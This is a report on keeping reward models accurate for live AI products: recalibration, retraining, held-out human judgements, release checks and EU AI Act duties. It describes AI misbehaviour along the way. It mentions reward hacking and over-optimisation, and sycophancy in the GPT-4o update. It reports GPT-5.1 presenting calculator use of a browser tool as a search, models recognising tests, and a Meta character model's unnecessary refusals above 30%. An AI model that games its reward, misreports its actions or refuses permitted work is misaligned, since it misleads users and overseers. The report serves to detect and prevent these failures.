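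Disagreement between the models can also guide which outputs people judge, as in DeepMind's continuous-updating experiment. A penalty discourages training on answers the models disagree about, because their scores may be wrong. Human judgements of those answers are valuable for the same reason. If a person judges answer B, which the three models score 5, 4 and −1, the judgement will correct at least one of them. Judging answer A, which all three score 2, would probably improve them little.

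In the formula from Hahami and colleagues, the cautious and exploratory rewards differ by a change of sign. For normally distributed scores, the cautious reward is the mean minus variance/(2β), and the exploratory reward is the mean plus the same amount. At β = 1, answer B gets a cautious reward of −0.8 and an exploratory reward of 6.1.

A live product needs to penalise answers on which the reward models disagree, but it also needs people to judge those answers. If the penalty stops the policy from writing them, people never judge them and the reward models continue to disagree. The company can avoid this by having the policy write several answers to each logged question without showing them to users. It trains the policy on the penalised score but sends the most disputed answers to human judges. If the judges like the new kind of answer, the retrained reward models should agree on a higher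 score and the penalty will shrink.

Results are mixed for using disagreement between reward models to choose which outputs people judge. DeepMind's selection method helped, even though the networks it compared all shared one reward model. But according to Eisenstein and colleagues, an earlier study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had negative results with reward model ensembles, and the pair suspected that shared pretraining was the cause. Selecting by disagreement would also miss an answer that three models all overrate with similar scores, such as 5, 4 and 4. People should therefore also judge some randomly chosen outputs.

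## How should the reward model be recalibrated against human judgements?

A company needs new human judgements to detect errors that all the reward models in an ensemble share, because the ensemble can only show where they disagree. It needs these judgements regularly, because its policy, its users and their questions keep changing. Figures from Meta's character team show how quickly a reward model can lose accuracy without them.

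### How fast a reward model goes stale

Nie and colleagues collected annotators' comparisons in batches and trained a new reward model after each one, on all the data so far. They then tested every model on every batch. The table shows how often the pointwise model chose the same reply as the annotator in logged conversations from late 2024:

| Latest training data | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
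|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost 15 points on a batch dated 25 days later. Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only about a third of its advantage over chance. On comparisons that annotators made during their own chats with the characters, the same model fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, which is no better than guessing.

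Retraining restored the reward model's accuracy. The December model did well on December's batch and slightly better than the September model on September's batch, so training on new comparisons didn't make it less accurate on the old ones.

The policy's drift was probably not the only cause of the decline. If it had been, accuracy should have kept falling from month to month, but the September model's accuracy dropped at the first new batch and then stayed level. The mix of conversations or the questions the annotators answered may also have changed between batches. Whatever the cause, a reward model's accuracy on its own batch was a very poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

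### Rescaling the scores

A company can recalibrate a reward model by rescaling its scores, retraining it on new labels, or reweighting its old labels. Rescaling takes the least work. Suppose the scores of two answers differ by 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, but in new judgements they choose it only 73% of the time. The formula gives 73% for a gap of 1 point, so dividing every score by 2 makes the prediction correct again.

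But the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same answers. Wolf and colleagues note that multiplying all scores by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change which of two policies scores higher. With a KL penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves less far but towards the same errors.

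A reward model can stay well calibrated as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with a judge designed to give accurate probabilities that an answer is correct. The researchers checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key. The judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. But the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy. Most chat replies also have no answer key to calibrate against.

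### Retraining on new labels

A reward model that ranks answers wrongly needs new information about those answers. Wolf and colleagues studied how best to add this information, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. The team trained a new reward model on the choices, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran one setup with four random seeds and the rest with eight. The KL penalty was only 0.0001, so it barely limited how far the policies could over-optimise.

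In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance for every way of combining the comparisons, as long as each round's policy started from the original one. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons, or a sample of the same size drawn from every round, worked less well.

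The results suggest that both newer data and more data help. A reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons held up much better than the first one, though it had no more data. Pooling the comparisons from every round then increases the total, which reaches 4,000 by the fourth round.

Most methods improved little after the third round. This is to be expected if returns to data are roughly logarithmic, since the fourth round enlarges the pool by only a third. Some over-optimisation also remained in every setup. Comparing the full spread of scores rather than the averages showed that the reward model and the gold model still diverged at high KL in every round.

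Pooling may look better in this experiment than it would with people, because a gold model's judgements stay fixed. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research in which preferences drift over time. Giving older comparisons exponentially less weight limited the resulting losses, while standard DPO deteriorated. If the weight halves every month, a three-month-old comparison counts one eighth as much as a new one.

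Meta's old comparisons seem to have stayed useful, since the December model trained on all of them and did well on every batch. Nie and colleagues credit keeping the annotation guidelines mostly unchanged. Another company could test whether its oldest labels still help by training one reward model with them and one without, then comparing the two on the newest batch.

### Combining reward models from different rounds

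Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the newest reward model with those from earlier rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights did not clearly improve on using the newest model alone.

One likely reason is that the older models were not trained on judgements of the current policy's outputs. Suppose the newest model has learned to give a worthless trick 0, while three older models still give it 4. The average is 3, so the policy could learn the trick again. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but it also keeps any unfairly low score that an old model gives to a good answer.

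With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked substantially better, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling the data. Pooling still has a practical advantage because the policy trains against one reward model instead of four.

### Restarting the policy

Correcting the reward model's errors may not repair a policy that has already trained on them. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round's policy: the original policy, the previous round's policy, and a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights.

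Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, even though their reward models had new data. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after so much training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a better answer only if the policy sometimes produces one. Blending the weights brought steady improvement but did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

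For a live product, this is a good reason to keep an old version that people have judged carefully. Restarting from it means repeating training and may lose real improvements made since. But continuing from damaged weights could be worse, because new labels alone may not undo the damage.

### Getting more from old labels

New judgements take time and money, so researchers have also looked for ways to update a reward model without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses importance weighting, a statistical method for making data from one source stand in for data from another. Each old comparison between answers A and B gets the weight:

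w = (P_new(A) × P_new(B)) / (P_old(A) × P_old(B))

P_old is the policy that wrote the answers and P_new is the current one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison has a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Training the reward model this way gives the most weight to the old answers that most resemble what the policy writes now.

A few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the rest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comparisons have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 labels are equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones. The researchers reduced this problem by raising the weights to a small power, usually 0.001, and further limiting large ones.

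They trained policies in up to three stages, refitting the reward model with new weights before each later stage. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the original labels and measured how often the policies' answers beat reference answers:

| Policy and task | Standard training | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
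| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from one seed each. The improvement is consistent, but reweighting may have contributed little of it, because the method also moves the KL reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate single-seed test, standard training reached 59.6%, and moving the reference while keeping the old reward model reached 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three, so about two thirds of the total gain came without reweighting.

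The weights were also very mild. At a power of 0.001, a comparison that has become a million times more probable counts only 1.4% more. Powers up to 0.03 gave no consistent improvement. The experiments are good evidence for the whole procedure, but weak evidence that reweighting old labels can fix staleness. Reweighting also can't help a reward model detect a new trick if the old comparisons contain nothing like it.

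These policies kept improving when training continued from one stage to the next, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies deteriorated. The KL penalty may explain the difference. It was 0.05 for these policies and 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues', so these policies had probably not collapsed before their reward models changed.

R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model at every step of policy training. The reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input along with its answers. For each question, R2M labels the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest as winner and loser, then trains the reward model on that pair. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. R2M updates only the scoring layer and a small added module, which limits the extra computation.

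On test comparisons from a public dataset, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate. Adding the untrained module reduced accuracy to 68.3% or 69.2%, depending on the policy, and training the module raised it to 77.4% or 78.6%. The policies also improved on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers, where the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.9% to 24.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 28.4% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

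The policy's activations seem to matter. Replacing them with random noise gave the Llama model a win rate of 25.4%, lower than with no update. Retraining only the scoring layer on its own labels helped slightly with chat but reduced the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%.

Because R2M labels its own training data, it can strengthen an existing error, such as a preference for flattery. A fixed public test would reveal this only if it contained similar answers. R2M might keep a reward model useful for longer between rounds of human labelling, but it can't replace those rounds.

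### Choosing what the judges see

To tell whether a correction worked, a company needs human judgements that weren't used in training. These should cover recent outputs of the current policy, since Meta's reward model looked fine on its old data. They should also include some comparisons with an earlier version's answers, because two current answers may share a flaw that retraining would then entrench.

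High-scoring answers need extra attention because training moves the policy towards them. Such answers were scarce in the training data, and Bai and colleagues give two other reasons why their reward model was less accurate on them: good answers are harder to tell apart, and two high scores tend to be close together. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of answers from the initial models, 70% on answers chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on answers from the weekly retrained models.

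Suppose a company takes half its sample from the top-scoring tenth of outputs, and the reward model agrees with judges on 55% of those and 72% of the rest. Agreement across the sample is 63.5%, but the sample overrepresents the top tenth. Weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 72%, or 70.3%. The company should report both the 70.3% and the 55%, because the overall figure alone doesn't show that agreement is lower on the top-scoring outputs.

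### How many judges per comparison?

Nie and colleagues found that tests against a single judge's labels can miss real improvement. Three annotators judged each comparison in a set drawn from user traffic. The team trained reward models on these labels and tested them either against a randomly picked annotator's choice or only on the comparisons where all three agreed.

The pointwise models' gains over a baseline without this training ranged from −0.1 to 1.2 points on the single labels and from 3.8 to 4.1 points on the unanimous comparisons. Pairwise models gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single labels and 5.0 to 5.8 on the unanimous comparisons.

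Noisy labels make any difference in accuracy between reward models look smaller. Suppose an annotator chooses the reply most people would prefer 70% of the time. When a reward model learns to get another 100 comparisons right, the number that match the annotator's labels rises only from 30 to 70. A true gain of 4 percentage points therefore looks like 1.6. If the labels come from the majority vote of three such annotators whose mistakes are independent, the same gain looks like 2.3.

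If labels are the main expense, judging more comparisons once each is a cheaper way to detect a change than collecting three votes on each. In this example, the majority vote needs only about half as many comparisons to detect a given change, but it uses about 50% more labels in total because each comparison needs three.

Having several judges assess the same comparison also helps explain why the reward model's agreement with people has fallen. The reward model may be out of date, or the answers may have become harder to tell apart. The second explanation becomes more likely if the judges also agree with one another less than before. A company could check this by sending perhaps a quarter of the comparisons to three judges.

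The recalibration results should include comparisons on which human raters disagreed. Unanimous comparisons are easier, so accuracy on them overstates how well the reward model handles ordinary traffic. Training data needs fewer votes per comparison, because Meta's reward models did about as well when trained on single labels as on unanimous ones.

### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose a reward model has agreed with judges 70% of the time and the company wants to detect a fall to 65%. The usual formula for the number of labels is:

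n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₀ = 0.70 and p₁ = 0.65, the answer is about 680 labels. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in agreement | Labels needed |
|---|---|
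| From 70% to 60% | 170 |
| From 70% to 65% | 680 |
| From 70% to 68% | 4,200 |

About 70 labels would be enough to detect a fall as large as the one at Meta, from 72.5% to 57.2%, so even a small company could check for one every week.

The formula treats the old rate as exactly known, which is reasonable if it comes from many thousands of labels. If the company has to estimate both rates from samples of equal size, it needs about 1,380 labels in each. To detect a 5-point fall among the top-scoring outputs, it needs 680 labels from those outputs alone. If half of a 680-label sample comes from them, the smallest fall it can reliably detect there is about 7 points.

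The labels must also be independent. Ten outputs from one user tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten outputs from different users. With a correlation of 0.1 between outputs from the same user, taking ten from each would raise the number of labels needed from 680 to about 1,290. Taking one output per user avoids this increase.

### Why a held-out set wears out

A set of held-out judgements becomes less trustworthy each time the company uses it to make a choice. Suppose a team tests 50 candidate reward models on the same 680 labels, and each model's true rate of agreement with the judges is 65%. Chance typically moves each result by about 1.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best candidate would appear to agree about 69% of the time, which would hide nearly all of a fall from 70% to 65%. Real candidates share some of their errors, so the effect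 would be smaller, but it grows with every round of testing.

Information from the held-out set can also leak into training even when none of its labels are used. If a team reads the reward model's failures on that set and collects more training comparisons like them, it is fitting the reward model to the set. Training on other messages from the same conversations has a similar effect.

One remedy is to choose a model using one set of prompts and measure it on another. Asghari and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts for choosing settings and another 1,000 for the final results. In their offline method, they saved a version of the policy every 160 batches and kept the one with the highest win rate on the first set. Because a long run produced about 20 versions, the selected version's win rate on the first set would have been slightly inflated, but the second set gave a fair estimate.

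A live product also has to replace its sets of judged outputs, because the outputs become outdated. A practical routine is to test the existing reward model on each new batch of judgements, then add most of the batch to the training data. The test is fair because the reward model has not yet been trained on those judgements. The company holds back the rest of the batch to test the retrained model.

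Cheaper checks can reduce how often a company needs to use its held-out human judgements. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. The models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The researchers caution that both models could share weaknesses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking how the distribution of scores changes and looking for outputs with unusually high rewards but little independent support. Such outputs would be good candidates for the next batch of human judgements.

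### When the judges share the bias

High agreement with human judges is reassuring only if the judges are right. A reward model learns the habits of the people who labelled its training data, so testing it on new labels from the same people can miss errors it shares with them. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the reward models agreed most with the crowdworkers whose choices they had been trained to predict. The largest model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers agreed with those researchers.

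The same team found three comparisons on which a reward model was confidently wrong. In each, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading information above one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, a question about how US presidential elections work, the higher-scoring answer gave the wrong number of electors. A judge who didn't check the facts could easily make the same choice.

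Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that human judges preferred answers whose flaw came with higher quality, and that repeated retraining did not curb the flaw without also lowering quality. A company can look for such a flaw by having judges compare two versions of an answer that differ only in the suspected feature.

The way a company selects comparisons can also hide a bias. Meta's team filtered out some pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, to stop the reward model from learning to rely on those features. This filter is sensible for training data, but in a held-out check it would remove the pairs most likely to show that the reward model favours long replies.

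The question judges are asked also matters. To collect data on harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from that answer. These comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies gave exaggerated responses to any sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. More labels of the same kind would not have solved this, and the researchers planned to ask for the best answer instead.

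A company can send part of each held-out sample to people outside the usual pool of judges, such as subject experts with time to check the facts. If they often reject answers that the reward model scores highly and the regular judges favour, the company probably needs to change the instructions or the choice of judges before the next retraining. Labels from before and after a change in the instructions may conflict, so the company should have some of the old comparisons judged again under the new instructions before combining the two sets.

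## Which checks should an update pass before it reaches users?

Even a freshly recalibrated reward model only estimates quality, and training pushes the policy to score well on it. A company deciding whether to release an update therefore needs evidence that was not used in training. Nie and colleagues checked new versions with their pairwise reward model as well as the pointwise one that guided reinforcement learning. The pairwise model's scores are only slightly more independent, because both models learned from annotators' comparisons. Tests with known answers, human judges and live use provide more independent evidence. It makes sense to run the simplest checks first, so that few users encounter a version that a simple test could have ruled out.

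### Fixed regression tests

A regression test gives the old and new versions of a model the same questions and checks whether the new one does worse. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of these tests, including CursorBench, and deploys it only if they show no significant regressions.

These regression tests are good at detecting lost skills. Meta's team ran nine public benchmarks on its character model. By V7, the model scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of maths problems, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. The team accepted these losses because people use the characters for conversation. After a regression test measures a loss, the company still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

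The tests miss whatever their questions don't cover. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described an instruction that limited the length of its coding assistant's messages. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, and the instruction went live on 16 April. While investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on 20 April. This change affected the model's instructions rather than its weights, but narrow tests could also miss a bad weight update.

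### Behaviour measures

Benchmarks of skills such as mathematics or coding mostly don't measure how a model behaves in conversation, so they could easily miss a rise in unnecessary refusals. Meta's team had each version answer prompts from recent traffic, then used simple rules or another language model to track characteristics such as length, moralising and unnecessary refusals. On internal traffic, the rate of unnecessary refusals rose above 30% in V5 and V6, which preceded the public launch, and was around 20% by V15.

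A company can measure only the behaviours it has thought of, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release process had no measure of sycophancy. One way to measure it is to ask the model each factual question twice, once plainly and once after the user states a wrong belief. Suppose the old version answers 5% of the plain questions wrongly, and 12% when the user states a wrong belief first. If the new version's figures are 5% and 20%, it is as accurate as before on plain questions, but the user's wrong belief now raises its error rate by 15 percentage points instead of 7.

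### Human side-by-side comparison

People can notice problems that nobody has listed. In Meta's pre-launch comparisons, an annotator chatted with a character and saw a reply from each of two versions at every turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, picked at random regardless of which the annotator preferred, so that the conversation history didn't favour either version.

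Human comparisons are expensive when the difference between versions is small. People preferred Meta's new pre-launch versions to their predecessors only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 independent comparisons, using the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for reward-model accuracy. Judges also share some biases with the reward model if its training labels came from the same pool of people. Someone who sees one conversation at a time also can't notice that thousands of others contain the same phrase.

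### Limited release

The company can then give the update to staff, volunteers or a small share of users. This catches technical faults that appear only in the real product, such as a tool that stops responding.

Staff testing works less well when staff use a different product from the public. Anthropic described a bug that repeatedly deleted its coding assistant's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

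A small release can also miss rare harms. If an update causes harm in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no harmful conversations.

### A/B test

Nie and colleagues ran an A/B test for every model update and every promising change to the training method. They typically gave the new version to a random 10% of users and compared them over seven days with another 10% who kept the current version. The main measures were engagement breadth and depth.

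Depth alone can mislead because it averages only over people who engaged. Suppose 40 of 100 users in the control group send 10 messages each. With the new version, a similar 40 users also send 10 messages each, and 10 people who would otherwise have stayed away send 2 each. Depth falls from 10 to 8.4, although nobody is chatting less. Breadth would rise, so reviewers need to read the two measures together.

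An A/B test can catch an update that raises the reward model's score but not engagement, as happened with V12. Random assignment also rules out many other explanations for a difference between the groups, such as a holiday or a news event, which would affect both. But the test doesn't help if the company measures the wrong thing.

### When the A/B test shares the reward's bias

An A/B test provides independent evidence only if its measures have different flaws from the reward. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did not meet this condition, because they measured approval partly through the same kind of clicks used in its training.

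Meta's version of this problem is milder. Its annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and its A/B tests also measured engagement. The rankings and tests can give different results, as they did for V12, but neither would show that a user chatted more and later regretted it.

Cursor's published test used somewhat slower outcomes: whether an edit stayed in the project and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. These are harder to raise through charm alone, but they aren't fully independent, because part of Composer's reward also came from its edits. Other outcomes would take longer to measure:

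- For code, whether it is still in the project after a month, and how often someone has had to repair it.
- For factual answers, whether experts who check a random sample find them correct.
- For personal advice, whether people surveyed several weeks later are glad they followed it.
- For companionship, changes in loneliness or well-being, measured as in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

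These are suggestions, not documented practice at Meta or Cursor. Each has its own weakness. Few people answer surveys, for example, and those who do may not be typical users. Measuring whether users return after a month would be a poor substitute, because a product can also retain people by making them dependent on it.

### Rollback

Rollback returns users to an earlier version. It is the only one of these measures that can deal with a failure nobody detected before release, but it can't undo harm already done. It also takes time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

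Restoring old weights leaves the bad version's conversations in the logs, and users' reactions to them may already have helped train the next reward model. A company could label every logged conversation with the version that produced it, so that engineers can exclude the affected period from training. It may also need to roll back the reward model.

### A five-hour cycle and a seven-day test

A week contains 168 hours, so 33 complete five-hour cycles fit into one seven-day A/B test. The table compares that pace with some other checks and events:

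| Check or event | Duration | Complete five-hour cycles |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o | About 24 hours | 4 |
| Anthropic's length instruction, from launch to removal | 4 days | 19 |
| Meta's A/B test | 7 days | 33 |
| An outcome measured after four weeks | 28 days | 134 |

If the test group keeps one version for the whole week, the test measures a version that the live product has already replaced 33 times. If the group receives every update, the test measures their combined effect, so a harmful update could go unnoticed among many good ones.

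Testing each update separately for a week wouldn't solve this, because the individual effects are too small to detect. Suppose 33 updates together raise breadth by 2%, or about 0.06% each. Several of Meta's tests had a margin of error of about one percentage point. Reducing that margin to 0.06 points would take roughly 270 times as many users, which is impossible when each group already gets 10% of traffic. A 0.06% drop in breadth would be equally hard to detect.

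A five-hour A/B test can catch a severe failure, but it collects only about 1/34 as much data as a week-long test, so its margins of error are nearly six times as wide. It also covers only one part of the day.

Automated tests are fast enough to run on every update, but frequent testing produces false alarms. Suppose a company checks 12 independent behaviour measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless update would then fail at least one check 46% of the time, and 33 such updates a week would produce about 20 false alarms. Lowering the chance to 0.1% per measure would cut this to one false alarm every two or three weeks, but smaller regressions would then pass.

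For a product like Composer, the practical approach is therefore to use automated tests to block individual updates, and to use A/B tests and human judges to review a week or more of updates together. Cursor says it runs tests before each deployment and reports an A/B result for Composer 1.5, but it doesn't say how many updates that result covers.

### Reviewing many updates together

Three further safeguards follow from this difference in pace: long-lived control groups, limits on total drift, and restoring an earlier version. The first two are inferences, because Meta and Cursor don't describe using them. The third is documented practice at OpenAI, but the storage schedule suggested below is also an inference.

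**Long-lived control groups.** A company could keep a small random group of users on one version for several months. Meta's control group received the current version, so each test measured only the effect of the latest update. If the eight measured changes in breadth compounded, breadth would have risen by about 21% from V8 to V15. But some of the gains may have faded after the first week, and Nie and colleagues say that the product's growth wasn't entirely due to model updates. Keeping a group on the launch version would have shown how much of the growth came from the updates.

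The control group, whose model stays unchanged, can be small. Comparing 2% of users with the remaining 98% gives a margin of error about 1.6 times as wide as comparing two groups of 10%. That is too wide for judging a small update but adequate for measuring several months of drift. The control group also helps explain changes in users' reactions. If approval falls even in this group, the users or their tasks have probably changed. The drawback is that these people miss real improvements, and the company must still give them urgent safety fixes.

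**Limits on total drift.** Behaviour measures need a fixed point of comparison, just as KL divergence does. If each update may raise the refusal rate by 0.2 points over the previous one, a week's 33 updates can raise it by 6.6 points. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version prevents this. A weekly full review would also roughly fit the invented limit of 10 nats used earlier, which allowed about 32 five-hourly updates.

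A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of the model's weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, each copy takes 140 gigabytes, and a week of versions made every five hours takes about 4.6 terabytes. This is a modest amount of storage for a company that can train such a model. Engineers could keep every checkpoint for a few weeks and every fully reviewed one for longer.

Stored versions also help engineers find the cause of a fault. If one of 33 updates introduced it, they can test the middle version, discard the half of the updates that can't contain the cause, and repeat. This takes at most six tests. This method works poorly for a fault that grew a little with every update, because no single update caused it. In that case, rolling back to the last fully reviewed version is safer than rolling back to the previous version, which would have almost the same fault.

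### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

Before the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In its May 2025 account, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' opinions.

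This is the most important of OpenAI's promises, because managers had relied on good numbers to launch the update despite testers' doubts. The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release, and said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

Later documents show some of these changes in practice. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. An accompanying safety report introduced test sets for both subjects and compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model, so OpenAI was already applying the new tests to an update of an existing model.

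OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check. Engineers take recent conversations from users who allow such use, remove identifying information, and delete the old model's last reply. The candidate model writes a new reply, and another model grades it for unwanted behaviour. After release, the engineers grade real replies in the same way to see whether the test correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

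The method can find problems that a fixed test set doesn't cover. In a retrospective study, it would have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 was using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, but it recognised some traditional tests almost every time.

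*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that for types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by at least half, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. But for GPT-5.4, simulation was no better overall than assuming that every problem would stay as common as in the previous model. It did better mainly where the frequency had changed substantially. Its largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of the calculator problem (1.7 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 35.2), probably because the simulated tools weren't realistic enough.

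These results suggest that simulation would be more useful for reviewing a week of updates than for judging each five-hour one, since most frequencies would barely change in five hours. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 would take about 99,000 simulated replies, which a model can write and grade far faster than people could. However, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, so it could miss a harm that develops over a long conversation.

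Anthropic has also announced stricter procedures for changes that might make its coding assistant less capable. It plans broader tests, gradual releases and "soak periods", which give problems time to appear before more users receive a change.

### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions specifically about systems that continue to learn after release. Both apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

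Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any loops that remain. In these loops, a system's possibly biased outputs influence its future inputs, as would happen if a hiring tool retrained on decisions it had influenced.

Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, also published by the European Commission, a provider must normally repeat the official conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Nobody can list every change that training against a reward model will produce, but a provider might specify limits on performance and total drift, and seek a new assessment if an update exceeds them. This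 is one possible reading of the rule, not an established procedure. Outside biometrics, providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. The duty on feedback loops now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The postponement doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so that article still applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113*. Article 43's reassessment rule can have little practical effect yet, because the high-risk classification and the requirements to be assessed don't apply until the later dates.

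Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The provision has no rule on whether many small weight updates can add up to a significant change.

These two duties probably cover few of the products discussed here. Euronews (2025) lists high-risk uses such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. General chat, fictional characters and coding assistance don't become high-risk merely because the model keeps learning. The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems intended only for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. The duties therefore mostly don't apply to ChatGPT, Composer and Meta's AI characters in their ordinary uses, though they probably would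 apply to a version built to rank job applicants.
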